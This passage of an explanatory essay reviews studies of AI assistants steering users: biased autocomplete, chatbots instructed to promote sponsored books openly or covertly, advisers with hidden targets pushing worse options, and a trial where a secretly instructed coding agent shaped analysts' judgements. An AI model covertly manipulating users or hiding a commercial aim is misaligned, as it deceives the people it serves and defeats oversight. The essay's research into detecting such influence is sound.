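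The interviews suggest that this is because a warning that the suggestions favour one side doesn't give the writer grounds to reject any particular sentence. The participant who accepted the points about fake news and harassment already knew they were negative, and accepted them because they were true. To correct for the bias, that person would have had to stop and think of the points the assistant was leaving out, and autocomplete interrupts that kind of thinking. A warning after the essay comes too late to change what the person wrote, and if people keep their views consistent with their essays, those views will still match the biased version.

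Williams-Ceci suspects that warnings may work only if they appear next to the biased suggestions. Bhat and colleagues recommend completing sentences at the cursor only when the writer's direction is already clear, and using a sidebar for suggestions that might change the writer's topic or opinion.

### How far biased assistants stand for ordinary ones

Researchers designed these assistants to favour one side. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the model's full-sentence suggestions supported its assigned view. Bhat and colleagues say that their strongest conclusions apply only to tools designed this way. An assistant that favours no side might have no such effect. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) say this is probably why Wambsganss and colleagues found no transfer of gender bias in an earlier study of student writing, where the assistant had no measurable bias.

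Hossain and colleagues' experiment supports this. They gave 123 students in Bangladesh a short biography of a graduate and asked them to write a career plan. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in the graduate's name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, some used a chatbot told to follow gender stereotypes, and others used a neutral chatbot told to go by the graduate's skills and experience. The researchers measured what share of each plan's sentences described achievement or independence, as opposed to warmth and cooperation. With the biased chatbot, this share was 24 percentage points higher in plans for men than in plans for women. The gap was 12 points among students who wrote alone and 3 points among those with the neutral chatbot. The last two figures are rough because each group had only about 40 students, but the neutral chatbot may have reduced a bias the students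 already had.

Suggestions don't always overcome a writer's own leanings. In *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), people wrote stories while a model suggested single words, which sometimes went against stereotypes, for example by making a doctor a woman. According to Hossain and colleagues, the stories still tended towards stereotypes. Single-word suggestions may be too small to redirect a story, or people may more readily follow suggestions that match what they already had in mind.

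However, ordinary assistants also slant text when nobody has asked them to. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models draft or improve social media posts on contested subjects, with instructions to preserve the original meaning. All nine shifted the opinions expressed in the posts. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made posts more favourable to every subject in one collection except atheism. The models spoke favourably of atheism when asked directly but tended to edit posts against it, so asking a model for its opinion would not reliably have revealed its slant. The researchers used software to score the opinions in the posts, and no human writer decided whether to accept the edits.

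Some edits change the meaning outright. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for the cars because the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks. A model told to correct only the grammar wrote instead that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America was not ready.

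Many people barely edit what an AI writes for them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced another version from the writer's paragraph, notes or rating of the proposal. Writers had to edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it in only 23% of cases, usually slightly. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and just over half of the time one reason they gave was that it expressed their opinion better. Yet it made their opinions seem more extreme to readers, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, which most writers said they would not want.

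Warnings did no better. In a follow-up with 669 writers, some twice had to click through a notice about effects such as making political opinions seem more extreme. They edited the AI's paragraph no more often than the others and liked it just as much. In another follow-up, telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't help either. Generating several versions and having software pick the one closest to the writer's position cut the exaggeration by 55%. But writers then preferred the AI's version in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, probably because the selection also made them sound less clear and confident. A company that wants people to use its assistant therefore has little reason to make that change.

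Abdulhai and colleagues found what looks like the opposite effect. They had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot as they pleased. Those who had it write much of the essay were 69% more likely to end up neutral than people without a chatbot, while those who used it lightly or not at all wrote much like the people without one. Since participants chose how much to use it, those with no firm opinion may have relied on it most. The two results may also be compatible. Röttger and colleagues' models always had the writer's position to work from and stated it more forcefully. A chatbot given only the question has no position to exaggerate, so it may well produce a balanced essay.

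These studies of ordinary assistants show that everyday tools alter what people appear to think and that people approve the altered text. None of them tested whether the writers' own opinions changed afterwards. The studies of biased assistants show that writers' opinions can change after their text is altered in this way, but it is still unknown whether the weaker and less consistent biases of everyday tools are enough to cause such a change.

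Naaman told Science News that he asks an AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the original idea is his. That should protect him from the interruptions that Bhat and colleagues describe, but only partly from the changes that Röttger and colleagues measured. Readers scored the AI's version and the writer's own on 20 qualities, such as confidence and clarity. The scores differed by an average of about 10 points out of 100 when the AI worked from notes or a rating, and by 5 or 6 points when it worked from a finished paragraph.

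## Advisers with an undisclosed aim

A chatbot that gives advice has more freedom than an autocomplete tool, which has to continue whatever its user has begun to write. Suppose the office manager asks a chatbot which firm to hire the boat from. It interprets her request, looks up the local firms, picks three to mention and describes each. If its operator earns a commission from one firm, the chatbot can favour that firm at any of these steps, for example by leaving out a cheaper rival or remarking that another firm's boats can feel crowded.

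On a page of search results, an advertisement is a separate item, so the manager can scroll past it, block it with software or learn to distrust the top of the page. She can't separate the advertisement from the answer in a conversation with a chatbot, because the same sentences answer her question and promote the firm. Any of those sentences could also appear in honest advice, since a good adviser recommends some firms warmly, mentions the drawbacks of others and leaves most out. To see that the advice is slanted, she would have to know what the chatbot would have told her without the commission.

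Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called advertisements in ChatGPT a "last resort", but the company began testing them in 2026. An advertisement displayed beside an answer is still separate from it, but promotion inside the answer removes that separation.

### A chatbot that promotes books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tested promotion of this kind on 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. (The researchers found out only after the experiment that they couldn't deliver the books, and paid people the price instead.) The software randomly made a fifth of the displayed books "sponsored", so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

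One group used a search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page. The other four groups used a chatbot running on one of five leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. For the first chatbot group, it showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. For the second, the researchers told it to persuade people to choose sponsored books. The third group used the same persuasive chatbot, but the researchers warned people that it would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored". For the fourth, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

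Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Their detection accuracy was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed nothing. They could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Finally, the researchers told them about the sponsorship and let them make that choice again.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book | Change after learning of the sponsorship |
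|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Chatbot persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot persuades and conceals it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

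Almost nobody detected that sponsored books were placed at the top, but the placement also changed few choices. People chose sponsored books 22.4% of the time with the search engine, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, and 26.8% of the time with the chatbot, about 7 points above chance. Roughly one person in nine in these two groups reported bias, but only 24% of the books they named in the search group and 38% in the chatbot group were sponsored, so many of them were probably guessing.

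Persuasion caused most of the sponsored choices, yet more than three-quarters of people noticed nothing. Those who did notice named the right books 80% of the time, so the hard part was realising that the chatbot was steering at all.

Talking to a chatbot instead of using a search engine made little difference by itself. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) found something similar when people decided how much to donate after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the groups. The chatbot may still have influenced people, by talking some into giving more and others into giving less. A chatbot with a fixed aim pushes everybody in the same direction, so its effects add up instead of cancelling out.

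### What concealment costs

The researchers told the chatbots to persuade people but not how to do it, then analysed the conversations. The chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book in superlatives. They also tied sponsored books to the reader's tastes far more often than other books, and described them in about 67 more words. Demonstrably false claims were rare, so a reader who checked the facts would usually have found nothing wrong.

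Much of the persuasion seems to have come from how the chatbots described the unsponsored books. They added caveats or warnings to these books more often than to sponsored ones, by 55 percentage points, and more often gave them flat descriptions that offered no reason to be interested, by 42 points. These two habits were better predictors of sponsored choices than any form of praise. The chatbots adapted to each conversation, so readers who were easy to persuade may also have prompted more of these remarks. But a dull description plausibly works well because it makes the book sound dull without making the reader feel pressured.

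When the chatbots had to hide their aim, they largely stopped giving rival books flat descriptions, and the difference fell from 42 points to 8. They also personalised their recommendations less. As a result, readers got a fairer account of the alternatives, and sponsored choices fell by 20.5 points, while detection accuracy fell by only 8.4 points. The behaviour that persuaded people also revealed the chatbots' aim, so they could not hide it without becoming much less persuasive.

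A shop that cares only about today's sales would therefore do better to persuade openly. Concealment makes sense for a shop that is more worried about complaints or regulators. Concealment still doubled the rate of sponsored choices compared with chance, and the share of customers who reported bias (14.6%) was not significantly higher than with placement alone. A regulator who relied on customers' suspicions could hardly have distinguished a shop that concealed its persuasion from one that used only placement.

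### Labels on the recommendations

The share of sponsored choices was 61.2% without the warning and "Sponsored" labels and 55.5% with them. This difference was not statistically significant, but the plausible range runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4. Reliably detecting a 5.7-point fall would take about 1,200 people per group instead of 400. The two groups also took part in different weeks, which weakens the comparison. Even with a fall of 15 points, the labelled chatbot would still have sold far more sponsored books than placement did.

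A reader can learn from a label that somebody paid to promote a book, but not that the payment has anything to do with the lukewarm description of the next book. The labelled chatbot kept disparaging the alternatives as much as before, and it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Similarly, warnings about biased autocomplete failed because they gave writers no grounds to reject any particular sentence.

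Even among people who saw the warning and the labels, 60% said they had noticed no bias or steering. The researchers suggest that some may have overlooked the labels, or seen them without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Others may not have considered a chatbot biased if it openly marked its promotions. The 35.1% detection accuracy therefore probably understates how many people knew which books were sponsored.

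A vaguer disclosure did no better in the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues. Some investors learned that their bank provided the chatbot and that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on which fund they chose. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of these investors chose the better one, compared with 34.4% of investors who had heard nothing about a bank. But the disclosure left out which fund would earn the bonus, so a suspicious investor would still have had to work out the fees herself, the task she wanted help with.

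### When the promoted option is worse

The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were as good as the others. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested advisers that promoted worse options. *PNAS* published a version of the study in September 2026.

Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary situations, either purchases or personal difficulties. Each situation had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. When choosing a fitness tracker, for instance, the best option was one that met the buyer's needs and budget. The others were a suspiciously cheap one that was available only by pre-order and might not exist, one that had unnecessary features and cost too much, and a low-priced one with a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget. For a conflict with a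 close friend, the best option was to deal with the problem actively, and the others were to avoid it, vent or blame oneself.

Participants rated the options, talked to an adviser for at least ten turns and rated them again. All the advisers ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had the results of the participant's personality test. A neutral adviser had instructions to serve the user's interests. A second had a hidden target. Under its instructions, it scored 100 points if the user ended up preferring one particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones and nothing for the best. A third had the same target and a list of established manipulation tactics.

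In financial decisions, people switched to a worse option about 60% of the time with either manipulative adviser. With the neutral adviser, they did so 35.8% of the time according to the 2025 version's summary, but 28.3% according to its results. In emotional decisions, the rate was about 42% with the manipulative advisers and 13% with the neutral one. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that the published version gives a shift towards worse options of up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones.

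The list of tactics did not reliably make the adviser more effective, but it may have made the adviser's hidden aim easier to notice. Among people who discussed purchases, 29% of those whose adviser had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those whose adviser had only the target. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so the difference is about six people. More may have had suspicions that they didn't mention.

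These numbers don't measure how many people would buy a tracker that might not exist, because the participants were judging on behalf of an imaginary buyer and had nothing to lose. People also often moved to a worse option with the neutral adviser, which had no hidden target. Sabour and colleagues suggest this may be due to biases in the model.

The fund experiment is stronger on both points, because participants invested for real money and one fund was better than the other however the market moved. Without advice, 64% chose the better fund. This rose to 87% when the chatbot promoted that fund and fell to 34% when it promoted the worse one. Being good at the task gave little protection. Some investors had put enough into the plan that the fund with the higher purchase fee was the better choice. Of these, 88% chose correctly without advice, but only 48% did when a chatbot recommended the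 other fund.

The same chatbot could prevent mistakes or cause them, and a change of mind after talking to one is not in itself a sign of manipulation. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ordinary AI advice on 30 kinds of decision. The advice was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and offered more points in favour of what they already leaned towards. On average, it still moved people away from their initial leanings, apparently because the information outweighed the flattery. Most of the experts surveyed had expected it to make people's choices more extreme.

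### What satisfied customers can tell anyone

Readers gave the persuasive chatbot an average of 4.16 out of 5 for overall experience. The chatbot that only put sponsored books first scored almost the same, and the search engine scored 3.85. The ratings seem to reflect how much readers liked using a chatbot. They showed no sign of the persuasion, even though it had more than doubled sponsored choices.

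Satisfaction fell a little when the advice was bad. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, 97.5% of the people who discussed purchases with the neutral adviser called it helpful, compared with 87% of those whose adviser had only a hidden target and 79% of those whose adviser also had the list of tactics. Investors in the fund experiment rated their satisfaction at 3.75 out of 5 when the chatbot promoted the worse fund and 4.08 when it promoted the better one.

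Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low satisfaction could prompt an audit. That might work for a company with many customers, but not for a single customer. Suppose satisfaction ratings have a standard deviation of one point. If one investor got good advice and another got bad advice, the one with good advice would be more satisfied only about 59% of the time. With about 150 investors of each kind, a company could usually detect the difference in average satisfaction. But it would also need ratings of advice it knew to be good, and it could not tell from a low average what was wrong.

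Asking people whether the advice was objective may not help either. Stanford (2026) reported on research in which people rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI systems as objective equally often. One reason may be that the systems seldom told users they were right, but supported them in neutral, academic language. When a user asked about pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed for two years, one model replied that this seemed to come from a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

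In the book experiment, people could also reject the book they had chosen and take the dollar instead. The researchers argue that more people would have done so if the chatbot had merely talked them into books they didn't want. People who had met the persuasive chatbot kept their books 7 percentage points more often than those who had seen only placement. That difference was not statistically significant, but the persuasive chatbot is unlikely to have lowered the rate by more than about 2 points.

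This is good evidence that people wanted the books at that moment, but weaker evidence that the books suited them. They chose minutes after the sales pitch, before reading a page, and they got their idea of the alternatives from the chatbot, which had disparaged those books. Most people in every group also took the dollar, although the average book cost $7.40, so few can have cared much which book they got.

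Whether steering harmed these readers depends on how well they would have chosen for themselves. Suppose a reader sees five books on her screen and would rate her enjoyment of them 9, 7, 6, 5 and 3 out of 10. If she can recognise the best one from its description, steering her to a random book lowers her enjoyment by 3 points on average, since the average is 6. If she can't tell them apart, her own choice would also average 6, so she loses nothing on average. In both cases she may be content with the book she reads, because she will never find out how much she would have enjoyed the other four.

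Some people changed their minds when they learned about the sponsorship. Of the roughly 150 who had kept a book after meeting the persuasive chatbot, 26 now took the dollar, while 5 others gave up the dollar for the book. In the search group, 10 of about 130 gave up their book. The researchers interpret the drop in people choosing a book as a reaction against manipulation, which would support Susser and colleagues' view that manipulation wrongs people whatever the outcome. Another, simpler explanation is that people had good reason to expect less of the book. Someone who chose a novel because a chatbot called it perfect for her has learned that the chatbot was instructed to say so. Most people kept their books, but some of them had chosen an unsponsored one and so had less reason to reconsider.

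The harm is clearer when the promoted option is worse by design, but the person may still not notice it. A buyer will realise something is wrong if her fitness tracker never arrives. An investor who puts everything into the plan and picks the worse fund ends up with about 2% less than in the better one, but if the market has risen, she still sees a profit and may credit the chatbot for it. Harm is less certain in the emotional scenarios, because the researchers decided which way of coping was best. Herdagdelen and colleagues avoided that judgement by making their analysts' agents favour one of two defensible options.

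Real sponsorship probably falls between these experiments. A firm may pay for recommendations because its product is good but unknown, or because the product is poor value and wouldn't sell without them, and you can't tell which from the payment alone. An advertiser could also match its products to each reader's tastes, which might make persuasion more effective and the readers happier.

The persuasion would have affected authors whose books were not sponsored, even if every reader was delighted. Each of the four unsponsored books in a list of five had about an 18% chance of being chosen with placement alone, but only about 10% with persuasion. Their authors were not part of the conversation, and in a real shop they would see only that their books were selling badly.

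## Experts who work with an AI agent

Choosing a book takes no training, and few readers in the book experiment cared much which one they got. Professionals who use an AI agent at work know their methods and put their names to the result, but an agent can still steer them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Herdagdelen and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts, using a coin flip to decide which options the agent would favour. On most of the choices that mattered, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured.

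### Four choices about a farm programme

The analysts spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative offered its members a programme of advice on running their farms, and about 40% of them had signed up. Its board wanted to know whether to extend the programme to everyone or discontinue it. According to *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the programme had to raise productivity by about 3–4% to be worth extending, but the board had not defined productivity.

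The analysts therefore had to make four choices before they could give an answer. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists two options for each choice, and a competent analyst could defend either one.

| Choice | One option | The other option | How it can change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | Farms that buy more fertiliser may grow more per hectare but no more for their money |
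| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences | Direct comparison with statistical adjustment | If the best farmers signed up, a direct comparison may credit the programme with their skill |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | The full membership | Farms that signed up may benefit more than the rest would |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by how much they produce | Small farms may gain more from advice than large ones |

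Difference-in-differences compares how much the enrolled farms changed after signing up with how much the other farms changed over the same period. A direct comparison measures the difference in productivity between the two groups, adjusting for other known differences between them.

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. Suppose the advice raises productivity by 5% on the enrolled farms but would raise it by only 1% on the others. An analyst who covers the enrolled farms correctly reports 5%, and the programme passes. One who covers the full membership, also correctly, reports 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6%, and the programme fails.

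For each analyst, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour at each choice, and a fifth flip decided which final recommendation it would favour. The agent received these preferences in instructions that the analyst could not see. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the instructions also told the agent to stay honest, falsify nothing and change its position if the data clearly went against it.

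Each analyst made four analytical choices and, on average, sided with the agent on about 3.4 of them, or 86%. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so without any influence the analysts would have agreed with it half the time. An analyst was on average 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

The formula for the minimum probability of causation gives (0.86 − 0.14) / 0.86, or 84%. So at least 84% of the choices that matched the agent's position would have been different if the coin had landed the other way and the agent had argued for the opposite option. If the agent had argued for neither option, analysts' choices would have matched the coin half the time, whatever their own preferences. Compared with that case, the minimum is (0.86 − 0.50) / 0.86, or 42%.

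### Who spoke first

KIberblick reports that in 77% of choices, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. The researchers think that many of the analysts had no opinion at that point, so the agent had no existing view to change. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. In 39% of choices, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives.

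KIberblick compares this to anchoring, in which the first figure mentioned pulls later estimates towards it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in 1974. The comparison fits the order of events, but the agent also gave reasons, whereas an anchor can be a bare number. The researchers did not randomise who spoke first, so the trial can't show how much of the agent's influence came from speaking first.

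An analyst who didn't know whether a farming cooperative cares more about land or money could have told the board so, and explained that the answer depended on what the board meant by productivity. People seem less willing to admit that they don't know when an AI offers an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. When advice was available, hardly anybody declined, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared automatically. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, but almost twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors made people with AI advice more cautious, but still much less cautious than people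 without it.

Those questions had right answers, unlike the farm choices, so the results may not carry over. But if seeing an answer on the screen makes people less likely to notice that they have no view, that would help explain why so many of the analysts asked no questions.

Taking a position first gave the analysts only limited protection from the agent's influence. They switched 60% of the time when the agent contradicted them and only about 7% of the time when it agreed. Since the coin made the agent agree half the time, analysts who had taken a position ended up agreeing with the agent roughly three times out of four, not much below the 86% for all choices. The 60% figure is imprecise because the analysts seldom spoke first, so it probably comes from only two or three dozen cases. The gap between 60% and 7% is still too wide to be chance.

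### Steering the steps steers the end

The agent's fifth lean, on whether to roll out or discontinue the programme, moved the analysts' recommendations much less, by a statistically insignificant 17 percentage points. That result proves little because, by the rule of thumb for sample sizes, reliably detecting a 17-point shift takes about 140 people in each group, and the trial had about 25. The true effect could be anywhere from roughly zero to 35 points.

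The agent's influence on the technical details seems to have carried over to the analysts' final decisions. In an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not planned, the four earlier leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The leans had been set at random, and the prediction used no information about the analysts, their experience or anything they had said. The 82% is a rough figure because there were so few recommendations to predict.

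The two results fit together because the final recommendation followed from the estimate. Suppose one analyst's agent favours yield per hectare and the enrolled farms, and her estimate is 7%. Another analyst, using the same data, gets 1% because his agent favours yield per unit of cost and the full membership. With a threshold of 3–4%, neither needs advice about what to recommend. An agent that argued for discontinuing the programme would have to persuade the first analyst to go against her own estimate. In the trial, analysts were 23 percentage points more likely to recommend against their own estimate when the agent argued for doing so, but this difference was not significant either.

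Someone who wants a particular conclusion may therefore do better to influence the definitions and methods than to argue for it. People are warier of an adviser who tells them what to decide than of one who suggests how to compare the options. If an assistant proposes that the office manager compare outings by their cost per hour outdoors, that measure may favour a boat trip over a museum visit before anyone has suggested a boat trip. She would then do the comparison herself and remember having done it.

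Checking the work would not reveal this kind of control. KIberblick points out that a review that looks only for errors will find nothing, because nothing is wrong with the decision. Turner makes a similar point about data analysis, which can look sound even though it depends on judgement calls its author barely considered. A reviewer would have to redo the analysis with the other options and see whether the recommendation changed. Four choices with two options each would mean 16 versions. An agent can run all 16 in minutes, but someone has to realise that there were four choices.

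### Persuaded, or just going along

In a study by Herdagdelen and colleagues, analysts who had worked with an AI agent remembered most of their decisions accurately after the task. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The study leaves open whether the analysts found the arguments convincing or simply went along with them.

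An analyst who takes an option because the agent proposed it, and then has to justify it, will naturally use the argument she has just read. If she repeats the argument, that fits this explanation as well as it fits persuasion. People in the choice blindness experiments had no trouble justifying faces they had not chosen.

An analyst with no preference lost nothing by accepting the agent's, because both options were defensible and the cooperative was fictional. That seems to explain the many choices in which analysts took no side and asked no questions. It doesn't explain the switches as well, because those analysts had a view and gave it up. Some may have found the agent's argument better than their own, and others may have seen no point in arguing.

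An experiment could distinguish analysts whom the agent persuaded from those who only went along with it by giving the same analysts a similar dataset a week later, without an agent. The persuaded analysts would tend to use the same measure and method again, while the others would choose much as if they had never worked with the agent. The board receives a report that depends on a coin flip in either case, but the difference matters for the analysts' future work.

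The trial is weaker evidence that the analysts failed to notice the influence, because the agent argued openly, on a screen where they could read and question its arguments. Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, as quoted by 新智元, nevertheless calls the result a classic case of subconscious manipulation, and KIberblick's headline says that experts follow the agent without noticing. An analyst asked why she measured yield per hectare will probably give a reason that has to do with farms. She can leave out the agent without denying that it played a part, just as scientists seldom mention the colleague who suggested a method when they explain why it was a good one.

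The analysts also rated whose recommendation it was, and 52% called it more their own than the agent's. They had some reason to, because the recommendation followed from their estimates, and the agent's arguments about the recommendation itself had little effect. If they were wrong, it was because they overlooked how much those estimates depended on the agent.

According to KIberblick, none of the analysts suspected that somebody had assigned the agent its positions, and those who followed it every time were just as confident in their recommendations as the others. They had no way of finding out, because each analyst saw only the reasonable arguments the agent made to them, and not the equally reasonable arguments it made to somebody else for the opposite option.

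### What expertise protects against

All the analysts had passed a test of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. About two-thirds had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, although just under a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably change how far people followed the agent. But the trial had only 50 analysts, so it could have detected only very large differences between groups such as veterans and beginners.

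Other evidence suggests that expertise does help people resist an agent's mistakes. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while they used an agent for a data science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more work to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. People with more expertise tended to break the task into parts and examine what the agent produced, though they finished less of the test.

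Those experts had errors to find, because an invalid solution contradicts the data or the rules of statistics, and an expert knows those rules. In the farm trial, yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost were both legitimate measures, so technical knowledge gave the analysts no grounds for rejecting either. The analysts were new to farming, and someone who had worked with cooperatives for years might have known which measure a board would want. The 86% figure may therefore be too high for experts working with an agent in their own field, though experts often have to work outside it.

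The agent also appears to have improved the quality of the work. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. But according to 新智元, 11 of the 61 analysts chose to work without AI, so the researchers apparently did not assign the agent at random. On those numbers, the percentages correspond to about 6 flawed analyses out of 11 without AI and 3 out of 50 with it. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but people who turn down an AI agent may differ from those who accept one, for example in how recently they learned their methods, so the agent may not account for the whole difference.

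Even if it does, the two findings are compatible. An agent can remove most of the errors from an analysis and still determine the conclusion, because the errors and the lean are in different parts of the work. The improvement may make the lean harder to notice. An analyst who has watched an agent write clean code for an hour has good reason to trust it and little reason to question its choice of productivity measures.

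### How far the result reaches

The trial consisted of one task with synthetic data, and no one's subsidy depended on the result. An analyst whose reputation or client was at stake might have questioned the agent more. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the protection against adjusting the plan to suit the data. Registering late matters for borderline results such as the 17-point effect on recommendations, but it could hardly explain the 72-point effect, which follows directly from comparing choices with coin flips.

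A more important limit is that the researchers told the agent to take a side. An ordinary agent might present both options evenly, or have no preference between them. On the second possibility, KIberblick reports that an agent that wasn't told which side to take picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Random choice would produce any particular combination only about 3% of the time. So the ordinary agent does have preferences on these questions, though nobody deliberately gave it any, and it could lead different teams to the same conclusion.

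This makes the trial more relevant to everyday use, but it doesn't show that an ordinary agent would influence people as strongly. An agent can consistently choose yield per hectare when it works alone and still present the alternative fairly when somebody asks. An ordinary agent could also have more influence than the agents in the trial, because if it uses its preferred measure without arguing for it, the analyst may never learn about the alternative.

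### Decisions that nobody asked the agent to make

Suppose the manager has booked the boat and asks her assistant to plan the day for 20 people within a fixed budget. The plan has the boat leaving at nine, lunch on board and a quiz in the afternoon, none of which she asked for. She shortens the lunch and sends the plan round, and a colleague who takes his children to school at nine can't come. The starting time was a default, and she kept it without thinking of it as a decision.

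Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, traced decisions of this kind in 638 conversations between people and chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. They used language models to split each user's goal into requirements, the smallest conditions that could be checked separately, such as a rest stop after lunch in a day's itinerary. The software then identified whether the user or the chatbot had introduced each requirement, and anything the other had said or done that led to it.

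Overall, the chatbots accounted for only 11–26% of the shaping of goals. They rarely set the main goal, but their share grew as the goals became more specific. They introduced 33% of the individual requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. In technical work, these included constraints, assumptions and checks that users rarely specified themselves. A low overall share can be misleading, as in the farm trial, where the board and the analyst set the goal but the answer still depended on the details.

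The chatbot also prompted some of the users' own requirements. Kim and colleagues examined a small sample of these requirements and found that 60% were reactions to something the chatbot had produced. For example, the manager herself asked for a shorter lunch, but only because the plan included a long one. Similarly, the writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed ended up writing about the assistant's subjects when they argued against its suggestions.

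After Kim and colleagues showed ten people an analysis of their own conversations with a chatbot, the participants' ratings of who had contributed what shifted by nearly 2 points on a five-point scale. This suggests that people have a poor idea of how their work with a chatbot came about. But the sample was very small, and the participants may have just accepted the software's account, in which case the shift was itself a result of AI influence.

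Surprisingly, agents that worked more independently introduced fewer requirements than chatbots did, only 5–6% in writing and data analysis and 18% in planning. These agents ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now well out of date. The method may also miss some of what agents do, because it detects requirements that become explicit in the conversation. For example, the software can trace a chatbot's suggestion to weight farms by production, but an agent that applies the same weighting in the middle of a long program may leave no trace of it in the conversation.

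Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Anthropic describes this as a division of labour in which people decide what to build and the agent decides how.

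The 70% figure shows who made the decisions, not what influenced them. If an analyst in the farm trial read the agent's case for using difference-in-differences and told it to go ahead, a reader of the transcript could reasonably attribute the decision to the analyst. People could therefore be credited with most of the planning decisions even if they followed the agent's suggestions in most of them.

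Experts also leave more to the agent with each instruction. A typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions by Claude and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Anthropic found that experts' sessions succeeded more often, so experts seem to be delegating sensibly. But a longer chain of actions contains more choices that the expert never sees, and in data analysis, planning and execution are hard to separate. An agent that writes code to take a plain average of the farms gives every farm equal weight, and so makes one of the trial's four choices. An analyst who reads only the result will not know there was a choice to make.

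## When nobody knows that an AI took part

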